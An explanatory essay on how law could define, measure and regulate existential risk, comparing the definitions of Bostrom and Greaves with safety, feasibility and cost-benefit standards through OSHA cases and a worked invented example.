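# How regulators can define and apply an existential-risk goal

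## What a survival goal must specify

Existential-risk regulation uses law to lower the chance that humanity goes extinct or never recovers from some other catastrophe. Writers on the subject have mostly focused on nuclear war, engineered pathogens, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Ordinary safety law deals with harms that recur, so regulators can count last year's deaths to see whether a rule has worked. They have no past human extinctions to learn from, and they could not revise a rule after one happened.

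Human extinction means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe over a stated period. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for the chance of very great harm on a global scale, from which humanity might recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe that killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of the world's population, but the population later recovered.

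A statute that only declares human survival as its purpose does not help an official decide whether to license a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses. The laboratory may very slightly raise the risk of extinction, its vaccines may lower that risk, and stopping the work would have drawbacks. *Why Aim Law Toward Human Survival* (Draper, 2022) notes a similar problem with climate targets, where there is a wide gap between setting goals and creating systems of regulation.

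Even a fairly exact moral rule can leave that gap open. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) proposes a rule he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This specifies an outcome and a measure but no stopping point, and an agency can nearly always reduce the probability of catastrophe further by giving up something else. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. An agency still needs to know how much of those other ends it may sacrifice.

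### The five choices

A usable survival goal must specify which outcome counts, how to measure its risk, how much risk is too much, what people may have to give up to reduce it, and who decides.

The outcome is the event that the law exists to prevent. The measure is usually a probability over a stated period. A yearly chance of 1 in 1 million comes to about 1 in 10,000 over a century, so the choice of period matters. Regulators also have to specify whose knowledge the probability reflects. Before the first atomic explosion, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts it as an existential risk at the time because nobody could then be sure. If the probability reflects what people know at the time, a new calculation can lower it even when the bomb stays the same.

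The level is the point at which a risk becomes too high. For humanity as a whole, the risk cannot be reduced to zero, because no precaution can remove some dangers. Bostrom's example is a change in the vacuum state of space, which might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and be on its way here. Requiring zero risk from a single activity usually means banning it. Short of a ban, the law might require that the risk be too small to matter, set a numerical cap, or accept whatever risk remains once further safeguards cost more than they are worth.

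A survival goal needs a rule for trade-offs because safeguards cost money, delay useful products and restrict what people may do. Some also reduce one danger while increasing another. Finally, the goal must name a decision-maker, which might be a legislature, an agency, a court, an international body or the firm that runs the activity. This choice affects the measure too, because a probability depends on evidence. A developer often has evidence that its regulator lacks, so the two can honestly estimate different probabilities for the same activity.

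The outcome has to come first, since nobody can check the probability of an event that nobody could recognise.

### Which outcome counts

The narrowest definition of existential catastrophe is human extinction alone. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even this definition needs refining. Humanity will eventually die out, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the definition must be limited to premature extinction. A legal rule can set that limit by naming a period, such as the next hundred years.

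Her other revision is harder to write into law. She replaces "the human species" with Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Our descendants might evolve into a different species without any loss, and some other kind of being, possibly artificial, might take our place and have the qualities that make humans matter. Bostrom uses "humanity" in a similarly broad sense. Under a statute that copied this usage, the death of every human might not count as extinction, as long as suitable successors survived. Regulators answer to living people, most of whom would presumably object. It is safer for a legal text to use the plain meaning of extinction, which is that all humans are dead and none will follow.

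A goal that covers only extinction leaves out two outcomes that humanity would survive but that trouble nearly everyone who writes on the subject. One is an unrecoverable collapse, in which a war or a pandemic kills most people, the survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. The other is a permanent global tyranny, in which one regime takes control of the whole world, holds it with advanced technology, and condemns most people from then on to miserable lives.

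How much this omission matters depends on what makes extinction bad. Derek Parfit, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, held that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everybody is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, because only extinction cancels the rest of human history. A goal confined to extinction goes further and counts only the first difference. With about 8 billion people alive, a war that left 80 million survivors would not breach the goal unless they later died out. An extinction goal therefore makes sense only alongside ordinary safety law and a separate rule for global catastrophes, a term that the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act defines.

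Bostrom defines existential risk more broadly. In 2002 he sorted risks on a grid by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called those that are both global and terminal "existential". He also defined an existential risk in words, as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that the paper defines the term in more than one way. The grid and the verbal definition do not quite match, because a terminal outcome on the grid is one that kills its victims or cripples their capacity to live the sort of life they aspire to, which depends on their own hopes. "Potential" refers to what intelligent life could become, whether or not anybody now hopes for it.

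An unrecoverable collapse counts on either version. Bostrom called it a "crunch" and suggested that survivors might be unable to rebuild because their ancestors had already used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easy to reach. A permanent tyranny also counts, in most forms as a "shriek", his word for an advanced future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable. How a tyranny is classified therefore depends on how long it lasts and on values, since Bostrom concedes that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable.

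One of Bostrom's asides shows how important that concession is. If a desirable future is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth arrival at an advanced "posthuman" civilisation in eighty years would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now alive would miss it without a breakthrough in life extension or the widespread freezing of the dead for later revival. Bostrom leaves the question open, but an agency with his definition in its statute would have to decide it.

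By 2013 Bostrom had rearranged the scheme into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He defines all four in terms of "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Permanent stagnation includes collapse without recovery and a tyranny that freezes technology. A tyranny that reaches maturity and then wastes it is a flawed realization. Bostrom says the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, whereas the other two classes require a value judgement.

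Confining the law to the descriptive half would still leave officials with a broad category, because stagnation covers much more than misery. A free, healthy and prosperous world would qualify if its technology permanently levelled off somewhat above today's level, which Bostrom calls "plateauing". He adds that permanently preventing any transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. An agency that applied these criteria faithfully would have to consider whether a strict and lasting safety regime, including its own, was an existential catastrophe.

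Greaves approaches the matter through value. Her starting point is an event about as bad as premature extinction, whether or not anyone dies out. If badness means how things actually turn out, nobody could say for certain, just after a global takeover, whether an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might yet fall. She prefers a definition in terms of expected value, which averages over possible futures according to their probability. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

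V(now) − V(C) > α × (V(now) − V(X)),

where V(now) is the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, V(C) is its expected value if C occurs, V(X) is its expected value if humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct, and α is a large fraction.

In an invented example, extinction scores 0, present prospects score 100, and a lasting tyranny scores 5, while overthrowing the tyranny restores the full 100. Greaves describes a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", about a 1 percent chance of overthrow. Its expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6, so the takeover destroys about 94 percent of the total. Greaves says that the threshold α might be 90 percent but that 50 percent would also be reasonable, and this loss exceeds both. If the chance of overthrow were 40 percent, the expected value would be 43 and the loss 57 percent, which is an existential catastrophe if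 α is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent. The same calculation applies to a collapse, with the chance of rebuilding in place of the chance of overthrow.

The chance of escape also reveals a problem with the word "potential". If potential means the best future that remains possible, a takeover that leaves a 1 percent chance of freedom destroys no potential. Greaves concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" amounts to expected value, and that it is less confusing to refer to expected value directly.

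Greaves tests the phrase "brings about" on a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If people then discovered the truth, their expectations for the future would collapse, and a definition based on simply updating probabilities on the news would count the discovery itself as the catastrophe. To avoid this, Greaves uses a method called counterfactual imaging, which asks what the event would cause, holding fixed whatever had already happened. She doubts that counting the discovery as the catastrophe would misdirect resources in practice, but a legislative drafter would still want a damning safety audit to count as evidence of a danger rather than as the danger itself.

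She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys a large share of humanity's expected value, calculated with the probabilities that the evidence supports. This is the most careful of the definitions and probably the hardest to administer, because somebody has to put values on entire futures. The risk scholars Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised such definitions for requiring this.

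| Outcome in the law | Unrecoverable collapse | Permanent global tyranny | What an official would have to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction alone | Left out | Left out | That the hazard could kill everyone |
| Existential catastrophe, after Bostrom | Included as stagnation | Included as stagnation or flawed realization | That recovery or progress would never come; for flawed realization, also what a good future is |
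| Existential catastrophe, after Greaves | Included if recovery is unlikely enough | Included if overthrow is unlikely enough | The value and probability of whole futures, and the fraction that counts as large |
| Global catastrophe | Included | Included if the harm is great enough | Very great harm worldwide, permanent or not |

Officials could not confirm an extinction after it happened, but they can examine beforehand how one might occur, such as whether a pathogen could reach isolated populations or how long the smoke from a nuclear war would suppress harvests. They can measure the deaths and lost output in a collapse, but not whether it will be permanent. Bostrom accepts that a plausible scenario of permanent collapse needs some account of why the survivors would fail to rebuild. Officials can also observe signs of tyranny, such as cancelled elections and universal surveillance, but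 they can only forecast whether it will last forever, and by then they would probably no longer be independent of the regime.

Greaves describes a partial solution that suits law rather well, which is to replace evaluative words with descriptive ones that pick out the cases one cares about. For instance, a drafter might specify the loss of nine-tenths of the world's population with no return to industrial production within a century. Any such proxy is arbitrary at the edges, and people with different values will think it misses important cases. Greaves is not convinced that scholars need a purely descriptive definition, but officials have more cause to want one when they must give reasons that a court can review.

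### Aiming at survival instead of avoiding extinction

Draper, a retired reference librarian at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, would state the goal positively, with law aiming at a longer life for the human species and for the planetary life-support system on which it depends. He argues partly from psychology, noting that a skier does better by looking for the open spaces than by watching the trees. His more substantial argument is that remedies can conflict. Heating homes with gas instead of coal may ease one problem while methane leaks aggravate another, and an agency that fights each danger separately will be unable to rank its priorities. A shared aim at least gives the agency a standard for comparing remedies.

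The aim also covers the condition of the systems that keep people alive, parts of which researchers already measure. Draper cites the ecological footprint, an estimate of the biologically productive area needed to support a population's consumption. The American footprint is 8.1 hectares per person, more than 4.7 times what the planet can supply per person. An official could verify such a figure, but it measures pressure on resources, and estimating how that pressure translates into a chance of extinction is much harder.

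Draper plainly wants to avoid collapse, but it is less clear whether his aim rules out tyranny. A tyrannical regime that kept the species and the biosphere in good order for a million years would satisfy the aim of longer survival. Draper would hardly welcome such a regime, since he warns that demanding absolute safety would require humanity to give up too much liberty, but that warning limits the methods and is not part of the aim.

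To keep the task manageable, Draper would have law address only risks that are foreseeable and significant. A risk is foreseeable if there is some factual basis for discussing it in advance. It is significant if it is salient, meaning separate and identifiable, and devastating, meaning that it would seriously impair ordinary life if it came about. Draper adds that law must treat threats to humanity's survival as significant by their very nature. Because the test doesn't consider probability, a 1 in 10 chance of extinction and a 1 in 10 billion chance could both qualify. Draper faults the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", for having no gauge of the degree of risk, but his own test gauges only how bad the harm would be. He left the details of what to build, and how it should work, for another article.

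Longer survival could be measured in expected years. If humanity faced a single threat with a constant yearly probability p, it would last 1/p years on average, which is a million years at 1 in 1 million and ten million years at 1 in 10 million. But if other threats add up to 1 in 1,000 a year, the same tenfold reduction in the first threat lengthens expected survival by less than a year, from about 999.0 years to about 999.9. An official who took the aim of longer survival literally could therefore not value one safeguard without estimating every other risk to humanity. A limit on the yearly probability from each activity avoids this difficulty, but it ignores how the activities add up.

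### An invented case

A hypothetical example with the same two probabilities makes the rival methods easier to compare. An activity earns $500 billion a year in revenue and $100 billion in profit. Each year it has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing human extinction. The only available safeguard is to license and continuously monitor everyone who engages in it, which costs $20 billion a year and cuts the yearly probability to 1 in 10 million.

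The example defines the outcome as extinction in the narrow sense and measures it by a yearly probability that everybody accepts. Real regulators seldom start with either one settled. The example leaves open whether 1 in 1 million is too high and whether 1 in 10 million is low enough. It also leaves open how much weight to give what the $20 billion figure excludes, above all the burden on people who must work under constant observation, and who may impose that burden on them. Later sections test these figures.

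## Reducing risk as far as is safe and feasible

The invented case left open whether a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1 million is too high. Officials could treat survival as a constraint, cutting the risk first and letting people pursue their other aims within the limits that sets. US law already handles some hazards this way, through two kinds of rule. A safety standard requires firms to cut a risk until it is insignificant, whatever the cost. A feasibility standard requires them to cut a significant risk as far as technology and the economics of the activity allow.

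Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, described the safety and feasibility standards in a 2003 article, *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*. Keating's *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) ranks the two standards and cost-benefit analysis by how much risk they permit. The safety standard normally permits the least risk and the feasibility standard permits more. Cost-benefit analysis permits the most, because it stops requiring safeguards once another dollar spent on them prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm. The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 applies a safety standard to pesticide residue on food. The residue must be low enough to give "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", and regulators set the level without considering cost.

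### The case for a constraint

Keating starts from the fact that people need their lives and their health to do almost anything else. Death and serious injury take away basic powers of action, and few benefits add to those powers to the same degree, so he gives avoiding harm priority over providing benefits. He also separates choices people make for themselves from choices a society makes for its members. Someone may sensibly lose a limb to save her own life, because she bears the loss and gets the gain. But if a factory's customers save money while its workers get cancer, adding up the gains and losses treats customers and workers as one person.

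The first point looks even stronger for extinction, since every other human aim depends on survival and nobody would be left to compensate. Simply adding up costs and benefits is also suspect because, if each life has a finite price, enough small conveniences spread over enough people will outweigh a small chance of extinction. A constraint rules out that trade-off, and it need not give life an infinite price. Keating thinks the idea of an infinite price misreads Kant's remark that beings with dignity are "above all price", and that Kant was objecting to pricing human life at all.

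Draper (2016), in *Human Survival, Risk, and Law*, extends the two standards from workers and consumers to the whole species. This extension is harder to justify than he suggests. Keating's 2003 account covers risks with four features: the injury is devastating, it is avoidable, it comes from a kind of activity that society needs, and the risk is certain to injure some people. If 100,000 workers each run a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal cancer, about a hundred of them will die, and the law must be justifiable to those hundred. A 1 in 1 million yearly chance of extinction lacks the fourth feature, because it will most likely never hurt anybody. Draper says only that "hopefully, and presumably" nothing about survival prevents the method from applying.

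The fairness argument is also somewhat weaker for extinction risk. Extinction would kill the customers and shareholders along with everyone else, so a few people would not be sacrificed for the convenience of the rest. Imposing the risk is still unfair to the billions of people who never agreed to it and gain little from the activity. The case for a constraint on extinction risk therefore depends more on consent, and on the impossibility of correcting a mistake, than Keating's case for protecting workers does.

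One part of Keating's theory that transfers well to existential risk is his view that the law should judge whole practices instead of single acts. A single cigarette is unlikely to kill a smoker, but the habit may well. Similarly, a thousand activities that each carried a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of extinction would together carry a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10 percent over a century. Officials who judged each activity separately might allow them all.

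### The steps in order

Officials first have to find that a risk is significant. Draper uses two conditions from Keating's 2003 article, which are that the risk must be salient and the harm devastating. He denies that a number alone can settle whether a risk is significant, partly because people have to judge how much they should fear a particular harm. Keating included the requirement of significance to protect liberty. Without it, a safety standard would require the removal of every discernible risk of grave injury, which would rule out nearly every activity.

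The regulator next asks whether people can do without the activity. If they can, and the activity carries an inherent and significant risk to survival, the safety standard applies and the activity must end. Draper's example is a worldwide ban on making CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, on the ground that humanity has substitutes or can otherwise manage without them.

The feasibility standard applies to activities that people cannot do without. Officials first determine the lowest risk that is technically attainable, meaning what engineers could achieve if reducing risk were their only aim, rather than what the best firms achieve now. They then determine the lowest risk the activity can reach at a cost that still lets it survive in the long run.

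The agency considers costs only at this last stage, and it never weighs them against the benefits of reducing the risk, because the legislature has already put protection from devastating harm ahead of ordinary spending. The agency still has to find out how much protection the activity can deliver, and cost is relevant to that because a rule no firm can afford amounts to a ban. If the agency also weighed the benefits, it would excuse firms from affordable precautions whenever the gain looked small, and protection would lose its priority. Draper adds that weighing the benefits would mean placing a value on all human life, present and future, which he considers impossible and morally repugnant.

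David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, gives a different reason, based on who bears the cost. His *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005) argues for the strictest rule that avoids widespread plant shutdowns. Pollution concentrates severe harm on victims picked at random, whereas firms usually spread the cost of controls thinly over their customers. *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011) illustrates this with a $10 million rule that prevents one painful death from cancer. If the rule adds $10 to the price of each of a million television sets, Driesen would enact it, because nobody is noticeably worse off. If it closes much of the industry and puts 10,000 people out of work, the harm is also concentrated, and he thinks an agency may reasonably hold back.

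### US workplace law as a working model

For toxic substances at work, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a whole working life of exposure. The courts have worked out much of what this means.

In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's attempt to cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. In the leading opinion, four of the nine justices held that the agency must first find that existing exposure poses a significant risk. They said that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol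 vapour as significant. They left the exact threshold to the agency and did not require anything close to scientific certainty. OSHA has since used 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as its usual benchmark.

Unlike Draper's two conditions, the justices' examples depend on probability, and this difference matters for extinction. Under the workplace benchmark, the invented activity might not need regulating, because a yearly chance of 1 in 1 million gives each person about a 1 in 22,000 chance of dying that way over 45 years. The Clean Air Act uses a much lower threshold. A lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million for the most exposed person triggers a further round of regulation, and the invented activity's risk over a 70-year life would be 70 times as high. Regulators chose these benchmarks for harms that society as a whole would survive, and none of them establishes what chance of extinction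 is small enough to ignore.

The later steps have firmer tests, which *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman, 2016) sets out. In 1981 the Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done", which ruled out cost-benefit balancing in setting these limits. To show that a limit is technologically feasible, OSHA needs evidence of a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet it in most of its operations. No plant has to have met the limit already, but someone must at least have conceived a technology that is likely to work. That condition could be a serious obstacle for an extinction risk, because nobody may have thought of a workable safeguard for some hazards.

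A limit is economically feasible if its cost does not threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry, even if it ruins some marginal firms. OSHA's analysts usually start by presuming that an industry can afford a rule if the yearly cost is less than 1 percent of the industry's revenue and less than 10 percent of its profit. If the cost is higher, the rule may still be feasible, but the analysts look more closely at matters such as whether firms could raise their prices.

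OSHA's 2006 rule on hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen used in several industries, illustrates the method. The agency considered six exposure limits, and Driesen gives the following figures for them.

| Exposure limit (micrograms per cubic metre of air) | Benefits that OSHA could price ($ million) | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60–1,587 | 1,762–1,815 |
| 0.5 | 57–1,496 | 996–1,033 |
| 1 | 53–1,382 | 552–570 |
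| 5 | 36–896 | 273–282 |
| 10 | 25–584 | 165–170 |
| 20 | 13–288 | 109–112 |

OSHA found that a limit stricter than 5 would destroy at least one industry, while a limit of 5 would close few plants or none, so it chose 5. Comparing the monetary costs and benefits gives much less guidance, because for every limit except the strictest, the cost falls within the range of plausible benefits.

### Masur and Posner's attack

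In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) closely examined the chromium rule and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on pulp and paper mills. They concluded that feasibility analysis leads to both too much and too little regulation, that it has no sound moral basis, and that government should not use it.

Critics of the feasibility standard argue that it leads to too much regulation because it ignores what consumers pay. A rule that barely reduces a risk at very high cost would pass as long as no plants close. Driesen objects that these critics assume what they set out to prove, since they define overregulation as regulation whose costs exceed its benefits. He also argues that a cost spread over millions of people does each of them almost no harm. Waisman's figures for chromium support this second argument. Waisman calculates that lowering the limit from 10 to 5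 cut each worker's yearly risk of a fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521, at a cost of less than $100 per consumer.

Driesen is right about the circular definition, but part of the objection still holds. A hundred rules that each cost a household $10 cost it $1,000 in total, and money and engineers devoted to a trivial reduction in one risk are unavailable for a large reduction in another. That should trouble even someone who refuses to put a price on life. A law can still turn out very well when Congress passes it without weighing costs against benefits, as it did the Clean Air Act. Draper cites an EPA study that put the Act's benefits from 1970 to 1990 at more than forty times its costs. EPA could calculate that figure because it could estimate the deaths that cleaner air had prevented, but nobody could estimate prevented extinctions in the same way.

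The complaint that feasibility analysis regulates too little is harder to answer, because the standard lets a danger continue if effective controls would close an industry's plants. Driesen largely accepts this. He concedes that his argument from concentrated costs cannot settle a choice between avoiding widespread closures and fully protecting life, and he relies on Congress to write stricter rules for particularly harmful substances. This is a main reason he supports feasibility only with reservations.

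Masur and Posner also question why plant closures should be the stopping point. They argue that firms can transfer workers, that some people lose their jobs at plants that stay open, and that most people who are laid off eventually find other work. Driesen has the stronger argument for ordinary hazards. He cites research showing that people who lost a job were less happy even after finding another, and US surveys covering 2001 to 2007 in which closures accounted for 43 to 49 percent of displaced workers. This evidence doesn't help his case much for extinction risks, because unemployment, however painful, is not comparable to the death of everyone.

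Their charge of vagueness has some merit. In the paper-mill case, EPA preferred an option that would close 2 of 158 mills to options that would close 4 or 9, but it had no principle for deciding when closures become "widespread". A legislature could fix that by naming a percentage, as Driesen suggests. He adds that cost-benefit analysis is no clearer in practice, and the chromium table supports him. Draper blames the ambiguity on legislators who used inconsistent language to reach agreement, and complains that Masur and Posner overlooked Keating's clearer 2003 account. That complaint is fair but limited, because officials have to apply the statutes that legislators pass.

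Another weakness of feasibility analysis is that the result can depend on how an agency defines the industry. Driesen replies that cost-benefit analysis has the same problem. When EPA tried to phase out asbestos, the cost per life saved was about $2 million to $4 million for asbestos products as a whole, but a court that looked at asbestos pipe alone arrived at $43 million to $76 million. Even if both methods share the problem, it still matters for feasibility analysis. A costly safeguard may end experiments that make viruses more dangerous if a regulator treats them as a separate activity, but the pharmaceutical industry can easily pay for it if the regulator treats them as part of that industry.

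For an extinction risk, Masur and Posner's weakest argument is probably that cost-benefit analysis keeps the cost of making decisions low. As Driesen observes, feasibility analysis and cost-benefit analysis both require estimates of what technology can do and what it costs, but only cost-benefit analysis also requires agencies to quantify the harm and put a price on it. An agency using feasibility analysis still needs some estimate of probability if, like OSHA after the benzene decision, it must first show that the risk is significant.

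### Why ability to pay should limit protection

Suppose a second activity poses the same 1 in 1 million yearly risk as the invented one and needs the same $20 billion safeguard, but earns only $30 billion in revenue and $5 billion in profit. If it cannot raise its prices enough to cover the difference, the safeguard would put it out of business, so a feasibility standard would not require the safeguard. The second activity could then go on imposing ten times as much risk as the first would with the safeguard installed. Humanity would be accepting the extra risk for an activity that people value less, at least as measured by what they pay for it.

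The usual reasons for a limit do not justify this. Driesen worries that closures concentrate harm on workers, but a government could generously compensate every displaced worker for far less than the value of avoiding extinction. He also points out that many hazards are cumulative, so regulators can make up for a lenient rule in one industry with strict rules in others. That works for smog but less well for extinction risk, where a single activity might be enough to kill everyone. Waisman defends the limit only where the industry still does more good than harm after taking every feasible precaution. That condition is sensible, but to apply it officials would have to assess the industry's benefits and remaining risk, which the standard was meant to spare them.

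Draper avoids much of the problem by applying the feasibility standard only to indispensable activities. If people can do without the second activity, its inability to pay is no defence, and it must stop. An indispensable activity may continue but must still reduce its risk. His answer therefore depends on who decides what is dispensable, and by what test.

He says that legislators, regulators and judges in turn shape the decision about what is significant. He then wonders whether that decision should go to a public ballot, a council of religions or a council of governments. He favours a single definition for the whole world but doesn't settle on who should make it. He describes what people need as what "we decide we cannot live without", and suggests looking for the point at which demand becomes inelastic, meaning that people go on buying much the same amount however far the price rises.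 That point can be observed, but it measures what people will pay for, not what they need. Addicts keep buying cigarettes as the price goes up, while a poor family may have to buy less food.

Keating's and Draper's own work provides a better test. Keating holds that people should sacrifice health only to gain more of something comparable. Draper likewise thinks that a reasonable group would accept a significant risk of extinction only if refusing it carried a comparable risk of death or the destruction of civilisation. On that basis, an activity is indispensable if stopping it would endanger lives on a similar scale. Farming would qualify, but a profitable form of entertainment would not. Research on dangerous viruses might qualify if the vaccines it produced lowered the risk of a catastrophic pandemic.

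This gives officials something to investigate, but it means they can no longer ignore the activity's benefits. They would have to estimate how many lives the activity protects, and how probably, and weigh that against the risk it creates. They would be comparing lives with lives, so they would not need prices, which is still an advantage over cost-benefit analysis.

Draper's version can also be too strict. It treats any threat to survival as significant, however improbable, so a dispensable activity with a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing extinction would have to end. Unattainable standards have caused trouble before. The Clean Water Act called for an end to all water pollution by 1985, and the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy, whom Draper quotes, warns that such targets risk an impression of "triviality and farce" and give regulators little help in choosing among the options between current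 practice and the impossible. The obvious fix is a minimum probability, as in the benzene decision, below which the law would not restrict even an extinction risk, but someone would have to decide what that probability should be.

### The test applied to the invented case

The first invented activity has $500 billion in revenue and $100 billion in profit. Its yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1 million is significant by Draper's definition. If people can do without the activity, the safety standard applies and the activity would have to end, even if the safeguard were installed. The safeguard would leave a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, which is still significant by Draper's definition because it threatens survival.

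If the activity is indispensable, the feasibility standard applies. The monitoring scheme is the only safeguard available, so 1 in 10 million is the lowest risk technically attainable. The scheme costs $20 billion a year, which is 4 percent of revenue and 20 percent of profit. Both figures exceed OSHA's screen, so its analysts would not presume that the activity could afford the safeguard. A closer look would show that the activity would still make $80 billion a year in profit even if it passed none of the cost on to its customers. Because the activity would survive, the law requires the safeguard. It also permits the remaining 1 in 10 million risk, since nothing feasible would reduce it further.

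Once officials have found the risk significant, only cost and the activity's ability to pay determine whether the safeguard is required. The same reasoning would therefore require the safeguard if it removed only a tenth of the risk instead of nine-tenths, or if the yearly risk had started at 1 in 10 billion. The economic test also leaves out the burden on the people being monitored, because that burden does not appear in the activity's accounts.

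## Weighing the risk by cost-benefit analysis

Unlike a feasibility standard, cost-benefit analysis accounts for how much a safeguard reduces the risk. A rule passes if its benefits, valued in money, exceed its costs, and the main benefit of a safeguard against extinction is the deaths it is expected to prevent.

The best argument for treating extinction like other risks is that governments already put a price on reducing it, usually without admitting it. A government that refuses a $20 billion safeguard has in effect judged the reduction in risk to be worth less than $20 billion. If officials never state the price, they can easily spend heavily on a small danger in the news and almost nothing on a large one. Applying one price to car crashes, air pollution and engineered pathogens lets them put money where it prevents the most deaths. The price comes, at least in principle, from what people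 would themselves pay for safety, so officials need no view on the worth of humanity's distant future. Regulators who use it also apply the same test to rich and struggling industries, which they do not do under the feasibility standard.

### How the calculation works

In its simplest form, the yearly net benefit of a safeguard is

Δp × N × V − C,

where Δp is the fall in the yearly probability of extinction, N is the number of people whose deaths count, V is the value of a statistical life and C is the yearly cost.

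The value of a statistical life is the monetary value placed on preventing one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value is $10 million. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay to reduce such risks, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, report that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

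In the invented case, the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 9 in 10 million. Counting all 8 billion people alive, it prevents 7,200 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit is $72 billion, so the safeguard easily passes at a cost of $20 billion. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the benefit would be $8 billion and it would fail. If the risk had started at 1 in 10 billion, removing nine-tenths of it would be worth only about $7 million.

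Regulators can also use the method to decide when to stop reducing the risk. The remaining risk of 1 in 10 million amounts to 800 expected deaths a year, so removing it would be worth up to $8 billion. A ban would remove it but sacrifice the $80 billion in profit that the activity still earns after paying for the safeguard, so the ban's cost would exceed its benefit.

Apart from the probability, the least reliable part of the calculation is valuing everyone's death at ordinary safety prices. Economists base those prices on what people pay to avoid dying when their families and societies would carry on. A mother who would pay $1,000 to avoid a small risk to herself might pay much more if the same accident would also kill her children. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher figure for a different reason. They argue that dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is worse than dying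 in a car crash. The EPA and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher value for cancer deaths on similar grounds.

### Posner's calculation for a particle collider

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and an accident at a particle collider. He is the father of Eric Posner, who attacked feasibility analysis. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of *Catastrophe*, goes through its figures.

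The collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a speck of unusual matter that would convert the matter it touched into more of itself. In the worst case, the process would continue until the Earth was a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts considered this extremely unlikely.

Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that number to include people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. He estimated a 1 in 10 million chance each year that the collider would cause extinction, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year. Over ten years of operation, discounted at 3 percent a year, the expected loss is about $500 million. He assumed that the research was worth $250 million a year and that the collider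 cost $1.7 billion. Its net benefit was therefore $400 million before counting the extinction risk and minus $100 million after.

The $50,000 value per life is far below the few million dollars that Posner accepted for ordinary risks. He cut the value of a life a hundredfold for probabilities of death below 1 in 1 million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. The amount people pay to avoid a risk already shrinks in proportion to the risk, so there is no need to cut the value per death as well. People also tend to overestimate tiny risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, such as the risk from strangelets.

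The cut has the strange effect of making human extinction by asteroid a fifth as bad, in Posner's accounting, as the loss of a quarter of humanity. He valued the loss from a strike that would kill 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, using a conventional $2 million a life because the strike's probability, about 1 in 250,000 a year, was high enough. He valued the loss from a larger and rarer strike that killed everybody at only $600 trillion.

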